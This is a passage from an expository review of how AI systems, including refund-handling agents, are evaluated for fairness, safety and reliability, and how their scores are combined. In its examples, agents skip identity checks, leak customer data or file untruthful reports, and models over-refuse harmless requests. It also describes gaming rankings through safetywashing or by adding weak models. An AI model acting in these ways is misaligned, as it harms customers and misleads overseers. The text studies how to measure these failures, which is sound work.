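In another of their examples, a company receives 90 applications from a majority group and 10 from a minority, interviews 20 people and hires two. If it gives minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview and then treats everyone equally, it interviews five of them and hires 0.5 on average. If it gives them the same advantage only at the hiring stage, it interviews two and still hires 0.5 on average. The overall hiring figure doesn't show that three fewer minority applicants get an interview in the second case. A later stage also can't always make up for an earlier one because, as Bower and colleagues note, a company that has interviewed only one or two people from a minority can't hire more than that.

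### When fair parts interact

Stages can affect each other even when they don't form a sequence. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that systems that are fair on their own can become unfair when they compete. It uses *individual fairness*, which requires a system to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision.

In a hypothetical example, an employer and a grocery service compete for the only advertising space on a web page. The employer bids half of the time for each of two equally qualified people. The grocery service bids 80 per cent of the time for one of them, a new parent, and 20 per cent of the time for the other, who buys fewer groceries. If the grocery service always wins when both bid, the parent sees the job advertisement only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of the time and the other person sees it 40 per cent of the time, even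 though the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing one advertiser at random before anyone bids. With equal odds, each person then sees the job advertisement 25 per cent of the time, but the page shows fewer advertisements overall.

Correcting the totals for men and women may not help the people who lost out. If the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for all women, it may reach more women without children but still be outbid by the grocery service for every mother. The totals would then look equal even though mothers were still excluded.

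Repeated attempts can also create a gap between groups that have the same average success rate on a single attempt. For example, everyone in one group might have a 75 per cent chance of success, while half of another group always succeeds and the other half succeeds 50 per cent of the time.

| | Everyone at 75% | Half at 100%, half at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| At least one success in two attempts | 93.75% | 87.50% |
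| Success in both attempts | 56.25% | 62.50% |

The first two rows are Dwork and Ilvento's example. They point out that a second chance brings every pair of unequal individuals closer together, even though the group averages move apart. The last row follows from the same assumptions and reverses the gap. A team that compares groups by pass@2 could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that uses pass^2.

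Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts separately can't show whether the whole is fair. Their results are mainly proofs, so they establish what can go wrong but not how often it does. The shop needs whole-run scores to detect small differences that add up, but it also needs step scores, because unfair stages can offset each other. If genuine customers in one group pass the identity check at 0.7 times the other group's rate, but those who remain succeed at 1.3 times the other group's rate in later stages, the overall ratio is 0.91. That meets the four-fifths rule, although the identity check has turned away many people who deserved a refund.

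Even an evaluation of a whole run can miss effects on later decisions. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) mentions research on feedback loops, in which a decision such as where to send police officers affects later, possibly unrelated decisions. If a refund agent writes "possible fraud" in a customer's file, another agent may refuse her next request. To find such effects, the shop would have to follow customers over several runs.

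### Criteria written by affected people

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to write their own fairness criteria for a program that rated people's credit as good or bad. The program, a simple statistical model based on 1,000 German credit records, was right 76 per cent of the time.

The sessions averaged about 95 minutes. Participants learned how the model worked and which features the law protects, then described fairness in their own words. Next, the researchers explained eight existing metrics and helped participants turn their ideas into measurable criteria with a software tool. The tool calculated the results immediately, and the researchers programmed any criterion it couldn't handle.

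The participants wrote 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing outcome metrics, all of which must hold | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about the procedure | 18 | 12 |

The paper's counts of people vary slightly, and elsewhere it gives 10 for the procedural rules. Eight participants wrote criteria for both outcomes and procedures. By contrast, Luo and colleagues say that AI experts commonly choose a single metric.

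Ten of the 18 procedural rules banned the use of certain information, such as the applicant's gender or whether they had a telephone. The other eight concerned how much each feature should count. One participant wanted credit history to count the most and gender and age not to count at all. Participants also wanted to protect groups that the law often doesn't. Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, only two were about age or gender, and one of the others protected unskilled workers.

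People with several criteria also had to decide how many the program must meet. Eight participants required it to meet some number of their criteria, including two who required all of them.

The study was small, covered only credit ratings and recruited participants with an average age of 31 through a university. It shows that people without training can write usable criteria with help, but not how common each view is among the public. The tool's ready-made parts for procedural rules may also have influenced the results, but they can't fully explain the number of such rules, because participants asked for ten bans on features even though the tool had no way to ban one.

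The procedural rules all concerned how information was used, which people can see in a simple model with a visible weight for each feature. Customers of a refund agent might also care about the order of the steps, or whether they can correct a mistake before the agent decides. Banning a feature has limited effect because other information can stand in for it. For instance, being a foreign worker may indicate race.

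People can also write combinations of criteria that no realistic program could meet. The eight metrics in the study included equal precision and equal error rates. Chouldechova's relation rules out meeting both unless the groups have the same base rate or the program makes no false accusations. A shop that asks its customers for criteria would have to check which ones can be met together, then ask the customers which they would give up.

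## Testing whether the scores measure different things

A shop can publish a profile with scores for six concepts, but the profile may contain only one or two distinct measurements. If refund agents with high privacy scores always score well for truthfulness, politeness and care too, the judge may be giving each agent one general mark under four names. To rule this out, the shop has to check both convergent validity (whether measures of the same concept agree) and discriminant validity (whether measures of different concepts can be told apart).

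### Several concepts and several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed how to test both kinds of validity at once. They argued that every score mixes the intended concept with effects of the method, such as the form of the questions or the habits of the rater. To separate the two, researchers need at least two concepts and two methods.

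Suppose the shop scores 40 versions of its refund agent on privacy and truthful reporting, using two methods for each property. One method is a judge that reads the logs. The other is a program that compares each data transfer with the list of what each recipient may receive, and each claim in the final report with the payment records. The shop then calculates the correlations between the four sets of scores. The figures here are invented, and those in brackets show how closely the scores agree when the shop uses the same method twice on the same property.

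| | Privacy, judge | Truthfulness, judge | Privacy, program | Truthfulness, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Truthfulness, judge | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| Privacy, program | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.95) | |
| Truthfulness, program | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.94) |

The two privacy scores correlate at 0.50 and the two truthfulness scores at 0.45. Both correlations are well above zero, as convergent validity requires, and higher than the correlations between scores that share neither a concept nor a method (0.25 and 0.20).

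A stricter requirement is that the correlations between the two methods' scores for the same concept also exceed the correlation between different concepts measured by the same method. The program's privacy and truthfulness scores meet this requirement, with a correlation of 0.30, but the judge's do not, with a correlation of 0.75. The judge's privacy score is more closely related to its truthfulness score than to the program's privacy score. A shop that used only the judge might have concluded that careful agents are also honest, when much of the 0.75 may come from a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske's last requirement is that the concepts relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used, which takes at least three concepts to test.

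Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as two regions on one scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, and validity is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two judges built on the same language model would therefore be little evidence of validity.

Many psychological tests did badly by these standards. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, three tests of "social intelligence" correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other and at 0.29 to 0.48 with tests of ordinary mental ability, so the scores gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

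*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the same criteria to language models that play users with set personalities. In 99 per cent of 360 tests, different methods agreed about a personality trait better than chance. Only 68 per cent also met both requirements for telling the traits apart, so checking only for agreement would have missed most of the problems.

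### Safety scores that follow general ability

Scores can also resemble each other because they all rise with a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this for benchmarks that developers use to measure safety. They collected the results of 26 chat models, all now superseded, on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each model's capability score was the single weighted combination of these results that varied most between models, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation.

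They then compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using *Spearman's rank correlation*. With n models, no ties, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If two tests rank five models in the same order except for swapping the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

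| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, with enough information to answer | Answers correctly despite a stereotype | 0.77 |
| BBQ, without enough information | Doesn't fall back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
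| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

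A test's label is a poor guide to what it measures. In BBQ, a test of social bias, half the questions give enough information to answer them. The makers included these as a comparison for the other half, but developers have reported the results as a measure of safety. The biosecurity score has a different problem. A company can't raise it just by making a model more capable, so it isn't open to safetywashing. However, its correlation with capability is −0.88, which makes the ranking almost as predictable as a correlation of 0.88 would.

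### A test of 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether benchmarks with the same label agree with each other and whether those with different labels differ. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen had capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and the other 39 had safety labels, such as bias, privacy, refusal (of harmful requests) and over-refusal (of harmless ones). They assigned these labels themselves, based on an existing classification and on what each benchmark's makers claimed to measure.

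The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four barely distinguished the best model from the median one, and the other four ranked models by how well they followed the answer format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions required a one-word reply, although 52 of the 1,000 questions had a two-step route as the answer, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those with the same capability label usually ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks with the same safety label agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For bias, refusal and safety detection, the correlations were often close to zero or negative, so a model could score well on one bias benchmark and poorly on another.

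The capability labels had the opposite problem. With summarization excluded, two capability benchmarks with different labels agreed as closely, on average, as two with the same label.

The researchers checked these results by looking at individual questions. They used a formula in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

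The researchers fitted the formula twice for each pair of benchmarks, first with a single ability per model, like one overall mark for mathematics and French, and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They held back 20 per cent of the answers and tested how well each version predicted them, measured by the chance that a correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than an incorrect one. If separate abilities hardly improve the predictions, one ability is enough to describe a model's performance on both benchmarks.

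| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Desai and colleagues found less need for separate abilities to explain scores on a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark than to explain scores on two reasoning benchmarks. This doesn't show that knowledge and reasoning are the same, because the open models they studied ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest models tend to beat the smallest at almost everything. They acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of this general ability before comparing the labels. Knowledge and reasoning might be easier to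 tell apart among models of similar overall strength.

Refusal and over-refusal were the clearest case of two distinct concepts. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so good scores on one went with bad scores on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Part of the 0.062 may reflect this opposition, because a single ability in the formula can only raise or lower both scores together. Evaluators need both scores, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for refusal. If the two were perfectly opposed, they would be one measurement with the sign reversed, but at −0.42 the ranking on one leaves most of the ranking on the other undetermined.

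### The effect of the scoring format

Some of the bias benchmarks measure both gender and racial bias, which allows a comparison close to Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Desai and colleagues found that gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender scores from two different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. This suggests that the scores depended far more on the benchmark's design than on whether it asked about gender or race.

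They also examined the scoring format, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models, based on whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that has to match an answer exactly, and free text that a judge scores. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they counted only two formats, judge-scored and everything else, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for a shared format and fell to −0.058 for a shared concept.

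This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because format and concept overlap almost completely in these data. Judges scored every refusal benchmark except one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. It is therefore hard to determine by regression whether the refusal benchmarks resemble each other because they use judges or because they test refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test called SGBench-mcq, grouped with other multiple-choice tests, but it is only one benchmark. The comparison of gender and racial bias is stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

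Desai and colleagues compared how strongly individual benchmarks correlated, on average, with benchmarks under two different labels, ignoring whether the correlations were positive or negative. The average correlation for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 stronger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question is, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

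The comparison shows that a rise in BBQ accuracy isn't enough evidence that a model has become less biased. It doesn't prove that BBQ measures only reasoning, because the other bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that even a good test of bias might correlate weakly with them.

The main findings don't depend on older models. When the researchers split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of the nine main results held in both groups. The ninth was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant with half as many models. All nine also held when a different judge rescored four of the benchmarks.

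### Whether agents show the same pattern

Each task in that study was a single question with a single reply, because the researchers left out longer interactions to save computing time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined agent benchmarks using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Its results complicate Ren and colleagues' finding, because scores for the same answers could track capability or not, depending on the scoring method.

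In R-Judge, a model reads recorded trajectories and decides whether each is safe. Its average accuracy on safe and unsafe trajectories correlated at 0.71 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe trajectories it recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. The benchmark's headline score is also flawed, because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

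The benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it recognised only 4 per cent of the safe trajectories in R-Judge. A weak model can do well on AgentHarm by failing at the harmful task, because the score doesn't distinguish failure from refusal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly found almost no agreement between the rankings of 11 models on four benchmarks.

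With only a few models, a correlation can easily arise by chance. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between the AgentHarm score and the share of safe trajectories recognised, which suggested a trade-off between resisting misuse and avoiding false alarms. When they tested 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They then repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, and a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce for unrelated scores. A shop with three refund agents therefore can't learn anything useful from correlations between their scores.

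### When a low correlation is not a fault

Some concepts are composites of parts that need not be correlated. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A baby can have a good heart rate and poor muscle tone, but the total is still useful because each part matters to the baby's condition.

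"Follows the shop's rules" is a similar composite for a refund agent, and might cover checking identity, getting the customer's confirmation and staying within a spending limit. An agent that always checks identity may still exceed the limit, so a weak correlation between the spending score and the others isn't a good reason to drop the spending rule. The shop can test each part separately by measuring it in two ways, and then ask whether the list of parts is complete.

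Calling a concept a composite can also become an excuse for a bad test. If two benchmarks are both meant to measure bias as a whole but rank the models in unrelated orders, their makers need to say which part of bias each one covers. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the rankings differ because bias has many parts or because one of the tests is bad. Desai and colleagues leave this question open for the safety benchmarks, since their method detects disagreement but doesn't explain it.

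Unreliable scores also lower a correlation. Under the usual assumption that the errors are random and independent, the correlation that evaluators can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Two scores that measure exactly the same property, each with a reliability of 0.6, would have a correlation of only 0.6.

Rare violations also limit how high a correlation can be. Agent B skipped the identity check in 40 of 100 runs and breached privacy in 10. Even if all ten breaches occurred in runs without an identity check, the correlation between the two kinds of violation would be only 0.41. The shop would learn more from the counts, which would show that B never breached privacy in a run where it had checked the customer's identity.

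### Correlations across models and within one model

A high correlation between two properties across models doesn't show that they are the same within any one model. Across many agents, success and privacy might be closely related simply because newer models are better at both. Within agent B, however, success could go with worse privacy. Suppose that nine of its ten runs with a privacy breach succeeded (90 per cent), compared with 71 of the other 90 (79 per cent). Passing on too much data might sometimes have helped to complete a refund. A developer who trained B only to succeed more often might then make its privacy worse.

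Ren and colleagues found a real example in the Brier score, which the study of agent reliability also used. In its original form, where lower is better, it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and a is its actual success rate at that confidence. The first part is the calibration error. The second part depends only on a, so more accurate models tend to get better Brier scores even when their calibration is no better.

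Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first part had a correlation of 0.20. Within a single model, however, accuracy stays much the same, so the Brier score can be a good way to compare calibration methods. Whether the score measures something separate from accuracy therefore depends on what evaluators are comparing.

### Process scores on trajectories

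No published study seems to have run a comparable test on process scores, measuring several concepts with several independent methods on the same trajectories. Existing studies cover parts of it.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used language models to score six properties of the same agent runs, including the choice of tools. For most pairs of scores, the overlap was between 4 and 40 per cent, measured as the share of runs flagged by either score that were flagged by both. The paper concludes that the six scores identify different kinds of error, but unreliable judges could also produce low overlap. If two judges each flagged 30 per cent of runs at random, the expected overlap would be about 18 per cent. To rule this out, the researchers would need to confirm each score's findings with a second method.

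In *ClawTrack* (2026), scores for four aspects of the process were all higher on average in successful runs than in failed ones. This may be because good work leads to success, or because a good result influences the judge's process scores. The process scores don't simply reflect the outcome, though. In one run, the agent received full marks for the task but only 0.38 for the process, after a long series of irrelevant searches.

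*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) examines what a process score adds when evaluators already know a run's outcome and cost. Psychologists call this *incremental validity*. On tasks in which agents wrote software tests, this added value depended on the size of the judge model, and simple counts could recover most of it. Showing the judge the outcome changed its scores, but showing it evidence about the process barely changed them. A shop could similarly check whether its privacy score helps predict complaints once it knows which refunds failed.

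The closest study to a full matrix is Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which covers 2,160 conversations from the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench. Two people independently labelled 120 of them for three concepts: whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im compared these labels with final-state scoring, a judge with and without the policy document, and a simple rule that checks whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred.

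When run twice, the judge gave the same verdict in 98.2 per cent of conversations, but it agreed with final-state scoring in only 56.2 per cent. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least ten of these, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the document. With the document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

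The simple rule caught all 11 too, but it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was allowed, and a working shop has no such key. The study also can't show whether a judge distinguishes between the three concepts, because the judge gave one overall verdict for each conversation.

A team could use edited logs to test whether a judge confuses privacy with truthfulness. It could take 200 compliant trajectories, insert a privacy breach into 50 chosen at random, a false final report into another 50 and both into 50 more, and leave the rest unchanged. The two faults would then be unrelated, and the usual margin of error for a correlation across 200 logs is about 0.14. If the judge's scores for the two properties had a correlation well above that, the team would know that the judge was mixing them up.

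## Combining scores and making a decision

A shop that scores refund agents on four different properties still has to choose one agent, and reasonable rules for choosing can lead to different agents. The table gives the scores of agents A, B and C again, followed by three ways of combining them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80 | 80 | 99 |
| Identity check before paying | 96 | 60 | 70 |
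| Customer privacy | 98 | 90 | 100 |
| Truthful final report | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Average | 92.25 | 82.25 | 92.25 |
| Geometric mean | 92.0 | 80.9 | 91.2 |
| Tasks that met all four standards | 69 to 80 | 29 to 60 | 69 or 70 |

### Averages and weights

Most benchmarks rank systems by their average score, which *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes as an unspoken utilitarian principle. In an average, a gain on one score makes up for an equal loss on any other. Agent C skipped 26 more identity checks than agent A, but it completed 19 more refunds, avoided privacy breaches in 2 more tasks and reported truthfully in 5 more. These gains total 26, so the two agents have the same average.

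The shop can give the scores different weights. If s, i, p and t are the weights for success, identity, privacy and truthfulness, A beats C when

26i > 19s + 2p + 5t

If the other three scores share the remaining weight equally, A comes first when the identity check gets more than a quarter of the total. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, A would come first 45 per cent of the time and C 55 per cent.

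One way to choose weights is to estimate what each failure costs. Suppose a failed refund costs the shop $8 in staff time. If one request in 50 comes from an impostor and the average refund is $60, a skipped check costs $1.20 on average. Counting only these two kinds of failure, A costs the shop about $165 per 100 requests and C costs $44. A becomes cheaper only if a skipped check costs more than about $5.85. This estimate assumes the number of impostors stays the same, but more may come once impostors discover that C skips three checks in ten.

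The *geometric mean* multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. It penalises uneven scores, so it puts A ahead of C, but only by 0.7 points, because a score of 70 is not low enough to pull the mean down much.

The last row of the table counts the tasks in which the agent did everything right. The totals alone give only a range for this count. By this measure, A is at most one task behind C and may be 11 ahead. Some people who wrote their own fairness criteria for a credit program similarly required it to meet all of them. The disadvantage of this measure is that a small lapse in a report counts as much as a payment to an impostor.

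### Dominance

C does better than B on all four scores, so B cannot come first under any weights. The shop can therefore reject B without agreeing on which scores matter most. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

A can't be ranked against either of the others this way. It does worse than C on three scores and better on one. It does at least as well as B on three, but B's reports were truthful more often (99 against 95). B would beat A overall if truthfulness received more than about 79 per cent of the weight and the other scores shared the rest equally. Few shops would choose those weights, but rejecting them still requires a judgement about how much each score matters.

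Dominance becomes rarer as evaluators add concepts. If each of four independent scores is equally likely to favour either of two agents, the chance that one agent dominates the other is 12.5 per cent. With twelve scores, it is about 0.05 per cent. Small chance differences can also create or remove dominance. C leads B in truthful reporting by a single task, and another 100 runs might reverse that lead.

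### Minimum scores

If the shop requires an identity score of at least 95, only A qualifies. This minimum is a *hard constraint* because no other score can make up for falling below it. If several agents met it, the shop could choose among them by a weighted average of their scores.

A minimum needs more accurate measurement than an average does, because a small error can change whether a system passes. A's 96 is based on 100 runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 90 to 99 per cent for its true rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was at least 95 per cent, the shop would need 181 runs with four skipped checks, or 59 with none. An imperfect judge adds further error. The judge in the earlier example would report about seven missing checks for A instead of four. A would then score about 93 and fail too, so the shop should correct for the judge's errors before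 it applies the minimum.

A minimum can also be too strict. Under the cost estimate above, the shop would save money by accepting C's skipped checks. The argument for a minimum is stronger when the law requires the check, or when the losses fall on people who gain nothing from faster refunds, such as a customer whose refund goes to an impostor.

Rabanser and colleagues use a similar argument to keep safety out of their overall reliability score. Their safety score combines the frequency and severity of violations, so an agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1 per cent of its runs still scores

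1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

If this agent scored 0.80 on each of consistency, robustness and predictability, adding safety to the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. An agent with the same three scores that never caused harm would score only 0.0025 higher. Yet a shop that used the first agent for 10,000 refunds a month would see about 100 of the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate hard constraint, under which no deterioration is acceptable.

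Enforcing such a constraint takes many runs. If an agent causes no serious harm in 100 runs, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without an incident. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody could verify by testing alone.

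### Counting wins

Averaging requires scores on comparable scales, and it isn't obvious how many seconds of delay equal one percentage point of accuracy. Evaluators can avoid this question by only ranking the systems on each measure. The best-known example is from Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a set of benchmarks from Stanford University. In the original 2022 version, the developers aimed to test every model they had access to on seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency (Liang, Mai and colleagues, *HELM Lite*, 2023).

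HELM ranked models by *mean win rate*. On each measure, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate is the average over all measures. With n models and m measures, it is

(1/m) × Σ (number of models beaten on a measure) / (n − 1)

If a tie counts as half a win, C has a mean win rate of 0.88 among the refund agents, compared with 0.44 for A and 0.19 for B. C leads by so much because a win rate ignores the size of each difference. A's 26-point lead over C on identity checks counts as one win, and so does C's 2-point lead over A on privacy.

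A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If system X beats system Y on two measures out of three, adding systems V and W can still give Y the higher mean win rate, even though the scores of X and Y haven't changed.

| Measure | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| First | X, Y | X, Y, V, W |
| Second | X, Y | X, Y, V, W |
| Third | Y, X | Y, V, W, X |
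| Mean win rate of X | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean win rate of Y | 0.33 | 0.78 |

X already had the highest possible win rate on the first two measures, so beating V and W doesn't raise that rate. Y's win rate on those measures rises from 0 to two thirds. Y takes the lead, although neither X nor Y has changed and X still beats Y on two of the three measures. A developer whose model is in Y's position could get the same result by entering two weaker versions of it.

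Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this problem in HELM's data on MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects. For world history, they ranked 15 models by average rank on accuracy, speed and length of output, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. Claude-3-Opus came third. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus, Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model caused a reversal of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

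In the later *HELM Capabilities*, HELM developers Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) rank 22 models by their mean score on five tests instead of their mean win rate, because the win rate depends on the set of models and small differences in scores can reverse ranks. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

Adding a model can't change the mean scores of the others, but the means again depend on how each test is scaled. One of the five tests, WildBench, gives ratings from 1 to 10, which Xu and colleagues convert to a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the ratings by ten instead would have made every gap between models on WildBench a tenth smaller and reduced the test's influence on the ranking. The leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a mean score of 0.679, against 0.674 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its lead came mainly from a mathematics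 test, and other models were best on each of the remaining four. Both models have since been superseded, but the example shows that ranking first may mean little.

Some ways of rescaling scores also make the result depend again on which agents are compared. Suppose the shop stretches each of its scores so that the worst of the three agents gets 0 and the best gets 100. A and C had tied at 92.25, but now C wins by 82 to 45. C's lead of 5 tasks in truthful reporting now counts for 100 points, while A's lead of 26 in identity checks counts for 72.

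### Benchmarks as elections

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) analyses these problems with *social choice theory*, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The paper treats models as candidates and tasks as voters. A *cardinal* benchmark combines numerical scores, as the mean does, while an *ordinal* benchmark combines rankings, as the mean win rate does.

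Ordinal benchmarks face a limit that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for voting in 1950. With at least three models and two measures, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a consistent order, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
- If every measure puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
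- No single measure always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the measures order X and Y, and not on any other model.

The mean win rate breaks the last condition. Another rule, *pairwise majority*, puts X above Y if more measures favour X than Y. It meets the last condition but can break the second. Gordienko and colleagues give this example from HELM's questions on formal logic:

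| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no model comes first. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many sets of three measures, so the figure doesn't measure how often a set chosen in advance would produce a cycle.

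Zhang and Hardt also tested real benchmarks, measuring their *diversity*, or how much model rankings differ between tasks, and their *sensitivity*, or how much irrelevant changes affect the overall ranking. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), the software for these measurements, lists adding weak models as an example of an irrelevant change. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. They conclude that existing rankings are highly unstable.

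This is a problem for a shop that has made sure its scores measure different things. If every score ranked the agents in the same order, almost any rule for combining them would choose the same agent, but the profile would be redundant. The more the rankings differ, the more the shop learns from having all the scores, and the more its choice depends on the rule.

Gordienko and colleagues point out that Arrow's result requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, whereas real measures may follow a pattern such as *single-peakedness*. For example, when models are lined up by size, each measure may have one best size, with models doing steadily worse the further they are from it. The smallest model might be best on speed, the largest on accuracy and one in the middle on some other measure. Pairwise majority then produces a consistent order. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models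 and measures from HELM, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, so evaluators can check for this pattern before they choose a rule.

A consistent order can still be the wrong basis for a decision. The refund agents produce no cycle, since C beats both of the others and A beats B. But C beats A by three measures to one only because the identity check counts no more than any other measure. Elections give people equal votes because their interests count equally, and that reason doesn't apply to a legal requirement and the wording of a report.

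### Measurement trees

Evaluators can calculate an overall score and still show everything that went into it. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, propose *measurement trees* for this purpose. Most of them work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute. The data are at the bottom of a tree, and each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it. Formally, a tree is a pair

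M = (H, F)

where H sorts the data into groups within groups, and F assigns each group a *summary function*. The function can be a mean, a median or a maximum, or even a language model that writes a short text, and it can differ from node to node.

The paper illustrates this with four data points, 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the first two form one group and the last two another, the mean of each group is 2 and so is the mean of the groups, which is the top-level score. Using maximums instead, the groups score 3 and 2, and the top-level score is 3. The grouping also matters. If the 1 is alone in one group and the other three are in the second, the group means are 1 and 2.33, and the top-level mean falls to 1.67 because the 1 now has half of the total weight.

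The shop could build a tree with two branches, one for service and one for rules.

| Node | Summary function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Mean of service and rules | 91.75 | 74.75 | 84.75 |
| Service | Mean of success and truthful report | 87.5 | 89.5 | 99.5 |
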